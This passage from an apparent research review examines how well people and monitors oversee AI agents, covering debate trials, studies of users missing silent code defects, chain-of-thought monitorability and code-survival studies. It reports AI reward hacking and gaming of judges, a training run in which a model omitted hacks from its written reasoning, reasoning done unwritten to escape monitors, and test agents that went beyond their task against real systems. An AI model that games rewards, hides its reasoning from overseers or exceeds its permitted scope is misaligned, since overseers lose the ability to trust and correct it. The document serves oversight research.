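Carro and colleagues tested debate and related methods on 507 people, using little-known facts about science and technology. In the debates, two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued opposite sides in three short turns each. About half the participants started with a mistaken general belief about the topic. After reading a debate, participants' accuracy on the two-option questions rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Consultancy made no significant difference (51.3% before, 48.8% after).

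Debate evidently corrected some false beliefs, but judges were still right only 57.6% of the time, slightly better than the 50% expected from guessing. Carro and colleagues got a larger improvement by combining several people's votes and weighting them by confidence, which raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. Letting people discuss the debate afterwards did not help. Judgements with a confidence of at least 85 out of 100 were right 75% of the time, but they made up only 28% of the total.

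*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) also found that people judged claims about COVID-19 more accurately after a debate than after consultancy with a single adviser. Among people with mainstream views, accuracy fell from 65.5% to 52.6% when the adviser argued against their initial belief. An agent reporting on its own work is much like a single adviser, because the rater hears only one account and the agent chose what to include.

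Debate can also supply the reward in training. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) had a model solve mathematics problems while a critic, played by the same model, argued that the solution was wrong. A weaker AI model acted as judge. Without the critic, the solver soon learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted. Adding the critic kept the judge accurate for much longer and raised the solver's best accuracy from 72.6% to 74.7%. Training directly on correct answers reached 77.3%.

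In early trials, the critic learned to write ever longer critiques and won on almost every problem, even when the solution was correct, because the AI judge favoured length. Kenton and colleagues solved this by limiting critiques to 150 words, which also left the critic less room to explain a genuine fault. Human judges might resist long critiques better than the AI judge did, but the experiment didn't include any. The researchers suggest that debate might also help with judging the records of coding agents, but they tested it only on mathematics.

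### Time, help and the length of a run

In Wen and colleagues' question-answering experiment, raters could not reliably judge answers unaided in the time allowed, but people without a time limit could settle the same questions. The programmers had a better chance because they could run the code, yet they still accepted nearly half of the faulty programs the model wrote after training. Ten minutes may have been too short for them as well. Wen and colleagues didn't vary the time limit, so their results don't show how quickly errors would fall with more time.

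Recchia and colleagues' participants lacked the background to recognise a plausible error, and did not gain it from help or more time. Jain and colleagues' raters improved with practice, on a task where anyone can look up the facts. Time and training therefore seem to restore a rater's judgement when the rater can find and understand the decisive evidence. When the rater cannot do both, help can increase their confidence without making their verdict more accurate.

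None of these experiments used a long agent run. Their largest item was a passage of about 5,000 tokens, around a thirtieth of what the models write in an average *SWE-Marathon* run. AI help could be more useful on a run that long, because finding the relevant line is a larger part of the work. It could also do more harm, because the rater is less likely to notice what the assistant missed. The same uncertainty applies to redesigned displays of the trace, which are another form of help.

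Quoted evidence without a verdict is the best-supported kind of help, which suggests that an assistant for the invoice job should show the rater the command that changed the tax code, the output that followed and the tests that never ran, and leave the verdict to the rater. An assistant that reads only the trace can't do this for a deletion that printed nothing. It would have to inspect the repository and run the export itself. Much of the evidence would then come from an automatic check, and the rater would still have to decide whether the check covers what the company wanted.

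## Experiments on people checking an agent's work

In 2026, two groups of researchers watched people check work that an agent had done for them. One group used a coding agent, and the other used an agent that operates a web browser. The researchers knew which results were wrong, as in the experiments on finished answers. Participants could run the code, look through the agent's screenshots or repeat a search themselves, but they didn't know whether anything was wrong, unlike the annotators who were looking for the origin of a known failure.

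### Silent defects in six small programs

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, had 36 people produce six short Python functions each with the help of a coding agent. Every task followed the same steps:

1. The participant read a brief that listed all the requirements.
2. The participant asked the agent for the function, and the agent wrote it directly into the file.
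3. The participant could read and edit the code, run it on their own inputs and question the agent.
4. The participant ran a set of hidden automatic checks and had to get a pass before handing in the work.

The instructions explained that the checks covered only basic functions and didn't guarantee that the code met every requirement.

The researchers controlled whether the agent's first version of each function was correct, contained a silent defect that passed the checks, or visibly failed the checks, with a comment that pointed out the problem. Participants worked on one case of each kind, saw how their three solutions had done, and then worked on one more of each kind in the same order. The order and the tasks varied between participants.

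Participants fixed the silent defect in 28 of 71 tasks (39%). How often they succeeded depended heavily on the defect:

| Task | Silent defect | Fixed | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add up charges and refunds | Ignores refunds | 9 of 12 | 6.1 min |
| Merge duplicate class tags | Separates "HIIT" and "hiit" again when sorting | 6 of 12 | 10.1 min |
| Build a waiting list | Keeps a member's first-listed request, not the earliest | 5 of 11 | 6.4 min |
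| Report each machine's status | Keeps the first-listed reading, not the latest | 4 of 12 | 7.9 min |
| List who attended each class | Drops members from their second class | 3 of 12 | 7.3 min |
| Merge overlapping class times | Also merges back-to-back classes | 1 of 12 | 8.7 min |

The 39% figure therefore depends as much on the six defects as on the people. If all six had been like the one in the last row, it would have been close to 10%.

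Participants submitted faulty code in the other 43 tasks. In 34 of these (79%), they rated their confidence that the code met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. They were almost as confident when they had missed the defect as when they had fixed it (4.12 versus 4.30 in the first round, 3.94 versus 4.22 in the second), so a developer could not identify the wrong verdicts by asking participants how confident they were.

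Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026) found the same overconfidence in a larger experiment, reported in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*. They showed 86 programmers short functions with AI-written assertions, which are lines of code that raise an error if a stated condition doesn't hold. The programmers recognised 74% of the correct assertions but only 49% of the incorrect ones, and their confidence was about 4 out of 5 for both.

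The time participants spent on a task predicted whether they fixed the silent defect better than their confidence did. Tasks in which they fixed it took 10.8 minutes on average, compared with 5.8 minutes for the others. Some of the extra time must have gone into the repair itself, so the gap overstates how much longer the successful participants spent looking. Spending longer also didn't guarantee success, since people spent more time on the class times than on the refunds but found the fault far less often.

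### Where the checking stopped

Most people who missed a defect had made some effort to check. Dissanayake and colleagues reconstructed what participants did in each of the 71 tasks from their messages, test runs and edits. The 43 failures divide as follows:

- In 6 tasks, the participant relied on the required checks alone.
- In 23, the participant made only general checks, such as running the supplied example again or asking the agent to "check" its code.
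- In 5, the participant tested a particular risk, but not the one that mattered.
- In 5, the participant produced evidence of the defect and didn't recognise it.
- In 4, the participant recognised the defect but didn't manage to fix it.

In 29 of the 43 failures, the participant never tested a specific way the code might be wrong. Neither rerunning the supplied example nor a sensible test with a cancelled charge would necessarily expose the refund defect, for example. Testing a charge followed by an equal refund would expose it immediately, because the total should be zero.

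One participant explained that when the example and the checks both passed, "I assumed the solution was correct." *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026), based on interviews with 17 professional developers, reports that some of them also treat passing tests as a guarantee that the code is right. A rater who reran the agent's own tests on the invoice export would be making a general check of this kind. To catch a rounding error, they would need to think of an invoice on which two rounding rules give different totals.

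Participants fixed 18 of 35 silent defects in the second round, compared with 10 of 36 in the first. They were no more likely to check beyond the minimum (91% against 92%), but they recognised the defect in 54% of tasks, up from 31%. By then they had seen their first-round results, and one participant concluded that the questions might contain traps. They had also had practice, and because every participant received feedback, the experiment can't separate the effect of feedback from that of practice.

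### After a visible failure

A visible failure might be expected to make people more careful with the next task. Overall, it made no difference. Participants fixed about 39% of the silent defects that came before the visible failure in a round and about the same share of those that came after it. Splitting the later ones by timing gives a different picture:

| What came before the silent defect | Fixed | People |
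|---|---|---|
| A visible failure | 12 of 24 (50%) | 12 |
| A visible failure, then a correct task | 1 of 11 (9%) | 6 |

The difference may mean that failure makes people alert and a single success reassures them again. It is barely statistically significant (p = 0.046), though it remains after adjusting for task difficulty. The second row also comes from only six people, and two more fixed defects would have tripled its figure to 27%.

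Fading alertness also can't fully explain the 9%, because it should only have returned people to the 39% they achieved before the visible failure. Either the correct task left them more trusting than they had been at the start, or the figure is partly due to chance. Dissanayake and colleagues rightly call their evidence suggestive.

### Tickets for the aquarium

The second group, from Microsoft Research and the University of Washington, studied Magentic-UI, an agent that carries out tasks in a web browser while the user watches or does something else. Its trace shows the plan, every action with a short explanation, summaries of groups of actions, and screenshots. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies with 12 people each. All the participants worked at a large technology company and had used agents before.

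In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once. One was to calculate how much a family with two adults and children aged five and two would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium instead of daily tickets, if they went four times a year. Twelve attempts reached an answer, and ten of those were wrong.

The most common fault was an invented number. In six attempts, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Three of the six participants noticed, but none of them got the right answer. The agent also assumed that the family lived outside Washington State, whose residents pay a different price. Only two participants noticed this, one because the agent asked and one because they happened to be watching at that moment.

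The failure rate of ten out of twelve is for person and agent together, so it doesn't measure how often people misjudged a finished answer. The question was also imprecise, because ticket prices varied by day. Of the three participants who noticed this, one wanted to use the average price, another the highest price and the third the weekend price. The researchers graded generously, accepting the agent's default choices unless the participant had asked for something else.

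In another task, relying on the trace misled a participant who was ordering pizza. The participant read in the log that the agent had put three items in the cart and believed it, but the cart held two. Other participants had doubts but did not pursue them. One saw that the agent was not using the aquarium's official website and decided, "I'm just gonna trust it."

### How a reasonable process persuades

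Participants had found the trace long and repetitive, so the second study tried three shorter displays. Twelve people, eight of them from the first study, reviewed finished runs and judged whether each answer was correct. They could also consult the full trace at any time.

| Display | What it shows | Right verdict on wrong answers | Right verdict on correct answers | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
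| Flowchart | The agent's main actions in order | 39% | 92% | 6.5 min |
| Citation | A written justification linked to screenshots | 52% | 83% | 6.5 min |
| Specification | A checklist of requirements and a list of the agent's assumptions | 65% | 100% | 8.7 min |

The percentages in the first column correspond to 9, 12 and 15 right verdicts out of 23. Each display also had its own tasks, two with wrong answers and one with a correct answer, so part of the difference may come from the tasks. The ranking of the displays is therefore weak evidence. The reasons participants gave are more informative.

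Six of the twelve accepted a wrong answer because the agent's process seemed reasonable. One wrote that "the steps it followed from the plan seem logical." This is a poor reason because most of these agents' errors were in how they carried out steps, not in which steps they chose. One task asked for hikes in Yellowstone that at least three people with children had recommended. A participant rejected the agent's answer after noticing that the process had no step to check whether each reviewer had children. The flowchart helped because a step was missing. If the agent had included the step but misread the reviews, the flowchart would have looked the same as one from a successful run.

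The checklist instead helps users check whether the result meets each requirement, and its list of assumptions shows choices that the user never made. But participants found it hard to relate the checklist to what the agent had done. They went back to the full trace eight times, compared with four for the flowchart and two for the citations.

If developers trained an agent on verdicts like these, they would reward it for following an orderly plan even when it carried out the plan badly. This is a practical example of the gap between apparent and true return that Lang and colleagues describe, except that people here often had the evidence available and didn't look at it.

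### Faster checks and misplaced confidence

In their third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues combined the checklist and the assumptions with the full trace. Participants could click a requirement to go to the relevant text and screenshot. Twelve new participants each judged eight answers, four with this display and four with the plain trace. Half the answers were wrong. Participants could use the web freely and had about five minutes per answer.

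| | Plain trace | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Correct verdicts | 35 of 48 (73%) | 37 of 48 (77%) |
| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Average time when they caught an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Average confidence when they missed an error (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The second row follows from the researchers' published averages. Participants caught no additional errors with the new display. The display's small advantage in accuracy comes from two correct answers that participants rejected when they had only the plain trace.

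With so few people, the true effects could be quite different. The 95% interval for accuracy runs from about half a standard deviation worse to almost a full standard deviation better, so the display may help more than it appeared to. The interval for time also includes zero. The interval for the rise in confidence after a missed error excludes zero, but only barely.

The checklist may explain that rise. The researchers prepared it by hand from the agent's account, so a requirement got a green tick whenever the agent had recorded it as met, even if it wasn't. They suggest that a row of ticks may have made people more confident. Participants also tended to check what was easy, such as the arithmetic, and to miss the error elsewhere.

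*HANSEL* (Zhang, Hwang and Nam, 2026) also made checking faster, using a display that picks out the web pages an agent relied on and reopens them with the same filters and search terms, so that the user can try things out. Fourteen people each did eight tasks, four with this display and four with an ordinary one. When they reached the right answer, they took 130 seconds with the new display and 168 with the ordinary one. When the agent's answer was wrong, they submitted the right one in 67.9% of cases with the new display and 60.7% with the ordinary one. This was a difference of two cases in 28, and the overall difference in accuracy was not statistically significant.

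Explanations can also do harm. In the experiment by Kaufman and colleagues, comments describing the AI-written assertions did not help participants overall. Participants were less accurate with inaccurate comments than with accurate ones, and more confident with inaccurate comments than with no comments (4.25 versus 3.99).

Any short display has to leave out most of the run, and often it should. Zhang and colleagues studied 96 runs by web agents and found that a person needed only about 3 of every 12 steps to verify the answer. The rest were page loads, dead ends and failed clicks. Choosing the right steps is difficult, particularly when the agent chooses them. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, analysed 5,851 sessions between developers and coding agents and found that the agent's closing report referred to about one action in eleven. The share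 was much the same whether or not the session later needed human correction, so readers could not tell from the amount of detail in a report whether correction would be needed.

### Approving actions one at a time

A person can approve an agent's actions as they come up instead of reviewing the run afterwards. This avoids having to read a long trace, but it doesn't ensure that people object when they should. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without a software background supervised a simulated agent through 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group was asked to approve each action individually. Another group first set a rule of "always allow", "always ask" or "never allow" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something.

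The group with rules mostly chose "ask", so they still had to make decisions during the run. Of the 148 out-of-scope actions that went through in this group, participants had personally approved 133. They saw fewer requests than the group asked to approve every action, but the share of out-of-scope actions they blocked was 20 percentage points lower. Tiredness from constant requests therefore can't fully explain careless approval.

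These side effects were in plain view and described in ordinary language before they happened. Some participants may have approved them because they thought the extra action was useful, which isn't a mistake in the same sense as missing a bug. The result for training is similar, though, because an approved side effect looks like behaviour the user wanted.

*Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested four ways of supervising an agent on live websites, with 48 participants. Plan-based strategies led to fewer problematic actions, but they did not do as much to improve people's ability to step in once such an action was visible.

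### Attention and expertise

People may miss a fault because they don't look closely enough or because they don't understand what they see. Psychologists studied the first problem long before there were AI agents. In the 1940s, Norman Mackworth asked people to watch a pointer for rare irregular jumps, and they missed more of them after the first half hour. Later research on automation described complacency, in which people monitor a machine less because it has been reliable. In 1983, Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out an "irony of automation", which is that operators get less practice as a system does more by itself, so they are less prepared when they have to intervene.

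In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) apply this research to AI agents and argue that supervising them wears down the skills that supervision needs. It is a position paper and reports no experiment of its own. Vigilance research fits raters imperfectly, because a rater can pause, go back and rest, while someone watching a live instrument can't. Research on complacency fits raters better. *Waypoint* (2026), a study of how developers plan work with coding agents, cites evidence that reviewers approve more and comment less as they see more agent-written code changes. That could be complacency, or a reasonable response to code that is usually good.

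*Looks Fine to Me* offers evidence of both causes. Lack of attention better explains the improvement between rounds, since people are unlikely to become much better programmers within one session. It would also explain why 16 participants fixed one of their silent defects and missed the other. Their skill was the same both times, but on average they rated their checking 0.93 points more thorough (out of 5) on the task they got right. However, they gave these ratings afterwards, and finding a bug may have made them feel more thorough.

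Expertise better explains the differences between people. Beginners fixed 16.7% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39.1% and advanced programmers 57.1%. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference, so delegating work evidently doesn't teach people to check it. A lack of expertise would also explain the five cases in which a participant had the evidence on the screen and misread it. It also limited Recchia and colleagues' freelancers, who had far more time.

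The skill groups were small, with 6 beginners and 7 advanced programmers, and participants rated their own skill. The beginners found 2 of 12 defects and the advanced programmers found 8 of 14. Expertise alone wasn't enough to find every defect, even in functions short enough to read in full.

The two causes are hard to separate because expertise guides attention. A programmer who has had bugs with back-to-back time slots will test that case first, while a beginner may run the supplied example five times and feel equally careful. The 29 failures without a specific test could have either cause. To separate the causes, researchers would have to recruit people by tested skill and randomly vary how much reason they have to be suspicious.

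Employers might improve raters' attention with bonuses, planted errors and shorter shifts, but these measures won't help a rater who doesn't know how the company rounds tax.

### Small samples, ordinary users and short tasks

These experiments are small. If the 71 silent-defect tasks were independent, the 39% would have a margin of error of about 11 percentage points, and the real margin is probably wider because each participant contributed two tasks. The finding that people miss many silent defects is still fairly safe for defects like these, but the result about task order is not. The individual studies of displays are too small to show that a display has no effect on accuracy. However, two independent teams found that their designs saved time, and neither could show that people caught more errors.

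The participants were users rather than paid raters, which also matters. One told Dissanayake and colleagues that the tasks felt low-stakes and didn't seem to deserve much effort. A rater whose job is to find faults, with a rubric and a bonus for correct verdicts, would probably do better. The improvement might be limited, since Wen and colleagues' raters had such a bonus and still accepted many faulty programs. Users also have an advantage over raters because they know what they wanted.

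Raters who provide training data usually compare two attempts, but none of these participants did. Suppose a rater compares a correct program with one that has a silent defect, notices the defect 39% of the time and otherwise guesses. They will choose the correct program in 39% + 61% / 2 ≈ 70% of comparisons, which is enough for a reward model to learn from. But if the faulty program looks neater and the rater prefers it whenever they miss the defect, they will be right only 39% of the time, and training will favour the faulty program.

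Raters would probably be more complacent outside the laboratory, where errors may be rarer. In the coding experiment, two thirds of the agent's first versions had some fault, and in the last Magentic-UI study half the answers were wrong. A rater who sees one bad run in twenty has much less reason to keep looking for errors.

The effect of length is harder to predict. These tasks took minutes, and the code was a single function. A three-hour run gives the rater far more to read, but it may also contain more faults, and the rater needs to find only one to know that the run failed. If a run has five silent defects and the rater independently has a 39% chance of noticing each, the rater has about a 92% chance of finding at least one and about a 1% chance of finding all five. A rater might therefore be quite good at rejecting long runs by a weak agent. If a strong agent leaves a single defect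 in thousands of lines, the rater's chance of noticing it is likely to be well below 39%, and there are no other defects to reveal the failure.

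## Evidence from agents in use: unwritten reasoning and failures found later

In most of the checking experiments, participants could have found the fault by running the code or reopening the website. But someone rating a real run may lack evidence that checking can't supply, because the agent may not have written down why it made a decision, and the consequences of its work may not have happened yet. Researchers have recently measured unwritten reasoning in tests of new models and tracked failures that appeared later in public code repositories.

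### Decisions without written reasons

Reasoning models write out their thinking, called the chain of thought, before they answer or act. It is often the only part of a trace that explains a decision. If the invoice agent edits a test for tax rounding, a rater who can't see the chain of thought can't easily tell whether the edit was meant to correct the test or just to make it pass. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* reports that checking this text for misbehaviour can be far more effective than checking actions and outputs alone. OpenAI also warned that this advantage could be lost with changes in training methods and data, or even with continued scaling.

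A language model does a limited amount of computation for each word it produces, so on a hard problem it writes down intermediate results and reads them back. A model that can solve more of the problem internally needs to write down less, which leaves less for a rater to read.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests leading models before release. Its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that allow monitors to catch misbehaviour are weakening. In the technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add that some are weakening faster than they had expected.

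One of the institute's measurements uses mathematics problems that a model must solve without writing out any steps. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the limit for the models tested before it was about 6 minutes. These times are estimates of how hard the problems are for people and don't measure how long the model works.

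Choosing a rounding rule for an invoice takes a programmer much less than 40 minutes. If the ability to reason without writing carries over from mathematics to coding, an agent could make many of the individual decisions in a long run without writing down a reason. It would probably still need written notes to coordinate three hours of work, but those notes might not explain the decision the rater is worried about.

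AISI also asked models to leave particular content out of their written reasoning. Recent models did this better than earlier ones, but 凤凰网 reports that they still had difficulty sustaining this over tens of thousands of words, which offers some reassurance about long runs. AISI tested this only with explicit instructions and gives no figures for how often models omit content this way in ordinary use.

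OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) examines what causes both abilities. Models whose initial training made them better at predicting text were also better at reasoning without written steps, and some changes to a model's architecture also improved this kind of reasoning. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can increase a model's control over what its reasoning contains. OpenAI considers the two abilities imperfect proxies for a monitor's performance, but concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their written reasoning as they become more intelligent.

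draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collects further evidence that better text prediction goes with more unwritten reasoning. Better text prediction is one of the main things developers aim for, so the written record can become less informative even if nobody trains a model to conceal anything.

These studies tested models and automatic monitors, not human raters. Unwritten reasoning may not matter much for an outcome judgement, since a rater can test whether the export rounds tax correctly without knowing why the agent chose its rule. It matters more for judging steps and for deciding whether a suspicious edit was an honest mistake.

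### When the reward depends on the written reasoning

Training can also remove reasoning from the trace. Google discovered this in a training run where a penalty for taking shortcuts had accidentally been acting on the model's written reasoning as well. A shortcut here means reward hacking, which is getting a high reward without doing the task as intended, for example by writing code that recognises the tests and returns the expected answers. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives measurements from this run, which was small and not part of any production model:

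| Measurement | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Words related to hacking in the written reasoning | Fell by 61% |
| Signs of hacking in the solutions | Rose by 26% |
| Share of hacks that the reasoning did not mention | Rose from 11.2% to 36.4% |

A developer who counted only the words would have concluded that hacking had fallen by more than half, when it had actually increased. The three figures together also allow a rough estimate of what happened to the hacks themselves. Suppose a sample of runs contained 100 hacks at the start, and that hacks increased in line with the signs of hacking:

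- At the start, the reasoning mentioned about 89 hacks and left out 11.
- At the end, there were 126 hacks. The reasoning mentioned about 80 and left out 46.

Unmentioned hacks therefore roughly quadrupled, while mentioned hacks fell by only a tenth. Much of the 61% drop in wording must have come from the model writing less about hacks it still mentioned. Someone reading the reasoning closely at the end could still have found almost two thirds of the hacks.

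*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026) quotes Google's comparison with a similar run in which the model's thoughts were no longer visible to the reward. Hack-related wording stayed roughly constant in that run, which supports the view that the penalty caused the drop. The comparison used existing small runs rather than a planned experiment, so the exact figures may not carry over to other models.

A human rater who reads the reasoning and rewards the run that seems better would put the same pressure on a model, without any accident. Suppose an agent edits the rounding test to make it pass in two invoice runs, but in one it writes that the rounding is probably still wrong. The rater sees this and prefers the other run. The two runs are equally bad, so the choice teaches the model only to leave out the admission. Lang and colleagues' theory predicts the same for an installation that hides its error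 messages.

The rater in this example is conscientious to mark down an admitted shortcut. A more attentive rater would catch more admissions and so put more pressure on the model to stop admitting shortcuts.

Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, use the run to illustrate why Google doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. A company that uses human raters could follow the same policy by hiding the reasoning from the raters whose verdicts train the model. Other people could read it, as long as their findings didn't affect the reward. But the raters would then have to judge long runs without the part of the trace that best explains them.

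Developers may also learn only later how much they could have trusted a trace. Cheng says Gemini 3.1 Pro turned out to have stronger control over its written reasoning than any current model. Nobody outside the company could have compared it with other models on this at release, because the benchmark that measures this control did not exist yet.

### Passing the tests and failing the review

Late outcomes are easiest to study in public software projects, which keep a history of every change. A person or an agent proposes a change in a pull request, and a maintainer responsible for the project decides whether to merge it into the main code.

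METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do, studied how many agent-written changes that pass automatic tests would also satisfy a maintainer. Four active maintainers of three Python projects (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest) reviewed 296 changes by five models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet. The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark made from real problem reports, and 265 of the changes had passed its tests while 31 had failed.

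The maintainers didn't know who or what had written each change. They also reviewed 47 human-written changes that their projects had merged, and accepted 68%. METR used that figure as a baseline, so a model whose changes the maintainers accepted 34% of the time would score 50%. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the agents' changes that passed the tests. Across all tasks, the models scored an average of 24 percentage points lower with maintainers than with the tests.

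Some rejected changes were verbose or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke unrelated code or didn't solve the reported problem, even though the tests had passed. Adequate tests would have caught both of these failures.

The tests were much more trustworthy when they rejected a change. The maintainers reviewed the 31 failing changes across 27 problems and found valid changes for only one problem. Rejections by other automatic checks have been less trustworthy, as AgentRewardBench found for web agents. OpenAI's analysis of coding benchmarks explains that tests taken from pull requests can be too strict because their authors wrote them to check one particular change, not every valid solution. People had screened SWE-bench Verified for such tests, which may be why METR found so few wrongful rejections.

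The 68% baseline is itself evidence about human judgement. Maintainers who were experts on their own projects asked for revisions to nearly a third of the changes those projects had already accepted, even though the changes averaged only about 17 lines. Many of the objections must have been minor, since the maintainers rated the human-written changes about 90% of the way to being ready on average. They also lacked the automatic checks they would normally use, and standards may have changed since the original merge. With only 47 changes, the baseline has a margin of error of about 13 percentage points, which METR's confidence intervals don't account for.

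The agents had only one attempt, whereas human contributors usually revise their work after comments. METR therefore doesn't interpret the gap as a limit on what the models can do, and newer models may have narrowed it. The gap is better evidence of a problem with using tests as a reward, since a model trained only to pass these tests would be fully rewarded for many changes that maintainers would send back.

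METR had earlier found that open-source developers worked more slowly when they used AI in early 2025. Its researchers think the difference between passing tests and passing review makes that slowdown slightly less surprising.

### What happened after the merge

METR's reviews were hypothetical, so nobody could follow what happened to the code afterwards. Records of real pull requests let researchers do this, but the original decision to merge isn't always the result of a careful review. *How Do Agents Perform Code Optimization?* (2025), a study of changes intended to make software faster, reports that developers merged 57% of agents' pull requests and 65% of people's. The median time to merge was 0.03 hours, or less than two minutes, for agents' changes and 2.65 hours for people's. Two minutes is too short to review much code, although a developer who had been working with the agent may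 have read the code before opening the pull request.

A rejected pull request doesn't necessarily mean that the agent failed. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) cites a study in which only 35.7% of rejected agent pull requests reflected a clear failure by the agent. A project can turn down working code because its plans have changed or somebody else has already solved the problem.

Several teams have therefore studied what developers later did to the code they had merged. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) followed 26,283 merged pull requests for 90 days. Developers reverted (undid) changes by OpenAI's Codex about half as often as changes by people. They reverted changes by Devin, another coding agent, about 1.3 times as often as changes by people. For Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code, the difference from people was too small to detect. None of the five agents' code needed measurably more follow-up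 work per changed line than human code in the same projects.

These results don't suggest that reviewers approve agent code that soon breaks. However, the agents may have received easier tasks than the human developers, and follow-up work is hard to count. *Will It Survive?* (2026) describes a 90-day study by Kraishan that counted later commits only to the file each pull request changed most, so it would have missed a repair to any other file.

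*Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?* (2026) tracked individual lines of code and found that lines written by agents survived at least as often as lines written by people, but a larger share of the later changes to them were bug fixes. The overall mix of changes differed only slightly between the two groups, and how long agents' code survived varied widely between projects.

*Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (2026) reviews this research and argues that the conclusion depends on how researchers measure. One line-by-line comparison found that developers replaced or removed agents' lines at 1.11 times the rate for human lines, a difference that could easily be due to chance. For bug fixes alone, the ratio was 1.49. But a study of whole files found that developers mostly modified AI-generated files to extend features and human-written files to fix bugs. GitClear's industry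 reports, which count revisions across millions of changed lines, suggest that developers revise AI-assisted code more often.

Some of this conflict comes from whether a study counts files or lines. A file can gain many new features while a few of its original lines need repair, so code that looks healthy in a study of files may look faulty in a study of lines. Grouping all agents together would also hide the difference between Codex and Devin.

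A more basic limit of all these studies is that they can count only the faults somebody noticed. If the invoice export rounds tax incorrectly and no customer complains within 90 days, the code counts as a success. A line can also survive because nobody uses it. The studies therefore provide fairly good evidence of how often merged agent code causes visible problems compared with human code, but weak evidence of how many silent defects reviewers miss.

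*Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* cites a study which found that people do about 83% of the maintenance on AI-generated files. The developers who discover a fault later are often not the ones who approved the code, and they have even less connection to a rater who judged a similar run during training. What they learn does not affect the reward unless somebody collects it.

### A security test that reached real people

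Faults in code at least leave a history in the repository. But an agent with internet access can affect people and systems unrelated to its task, which nobody judging that task would normally examine.

In August 2026, AISI reported that agents in one of its cybersecurity tests had gone beyond their task and taken sustained action against real people. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (AISI, 2026) explains that the institute had given the agents internet access so that they would have the same tools as a real attacker. In a small number of runs, the agents used that access against real systems.

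The institute paused its highest-risk cybersecurity tests and tightened its controls on internet access. It also promised to monitor tests in real time and reconsider their design. The promise of real-time monitoring after the incident suggests that staff had previously relied heavily on reviewing runs after they ended, when they could discover side effects but not prevent them.

A reward for this kind of task would normally depend on whether the agent had broken into the intended target. A human rater or a program could judge that correctly and still reward a run that harmed outsiders. To catch the harm, either would need to check for it separately and know where to look. AISI describes the incident as one of several in which agents did things during tests that their operators had not intended, but it doesn't give a rate for such side effects.

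### Why the reward cannot wait

Waiting for late failures to appear would make training too slow. Suppose a developer rewarded an agent only if its code was still in place after 90 days. The developer needs each batch of rollouts to be rewarded before updating the model, and needs the updated model to produce the next batch. With a 90-day wait for each batch, the developer could make about four updates a year, and a training run with 1,000 updates would take almost 250 years.

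The developer could continue training while waiting, but the rewards would then apply to the behaviour of a much older model. The current model might no longer make the same mistakes, or might make new ones. Training methods can correct for small differences between the model that produced a run and the model being updated, but the correction becomes unreliable when the two behave very differently.

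Waiting for failures to appear in use also doesn't work when a model attempts each task several times, as is usual in training. If eight attempts each produce an invoice export, the company can put only one into use. Nobody will complain about or repair the other seven, so the developer can't compare all eight by what happened later.

Even for the version that goes into use, a later failure can have many causes. If the export breaks after six months, the agent may have written fragile code, or another developer may have changed the invoice format without checking what depended on it. A reward that penalized the agent in both cases would be noisy, and a person would have to investigate to find out which case applies.

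Human raters and programs that compute environment-verified rewards both have to score a rollout from what is observable when it ends. Replacing raters with a program therefore doesn't by itself give training any more information about what happens afterward.

However, when METR's maintainers rejected working code for its quality, they were partly using their experience to predict that it would be hard to maintain. This is a real advantage of human judgement over tests that check only the code's behaviour, but METR didn't measure how often such predictions come true. Someone could measure this by asking maintainers to review old changes whose later history is known, without showing them that history.

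A developer could also avoid the wait by training a reward model on past merges to predict whether new code will last. *Will It Survive?* investigates whether such predictions are possible at the time of the merge. The predictions could use only signs visible by then. A model trained against them might also learn to produce code that looks durable, just as earlier models learned to exploit weaknesses in reward models built from human comparisons.

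Outcomes that arrive late can still improve training, but more slowly. A developer can use them to choose between finished models, or turn each failure into a test for the next model. If this year's export crashes for a customer with 200,000 invoices, the developer can test next year's agents with that many.

### Late results that a test can bring forward

A test can reveal a late failure early if the tester can create now the conditions that would cause it later. For the invoice service, some outcomes are much easier to bring forward than others:

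| Late outcome | Can a test bring it forward? |
|---|---|
| The export fails for a very large customer | Yes, by generating a large set of invoices |
| It fails at the end of a month or a leap year | Yes, by changing the computer's clock |
| It breaks an older feature | Yes, by comparing the old and new versions, if the tests cover that feature |
| It loses data when the server crashes | Yes, by stopping the server during an export |
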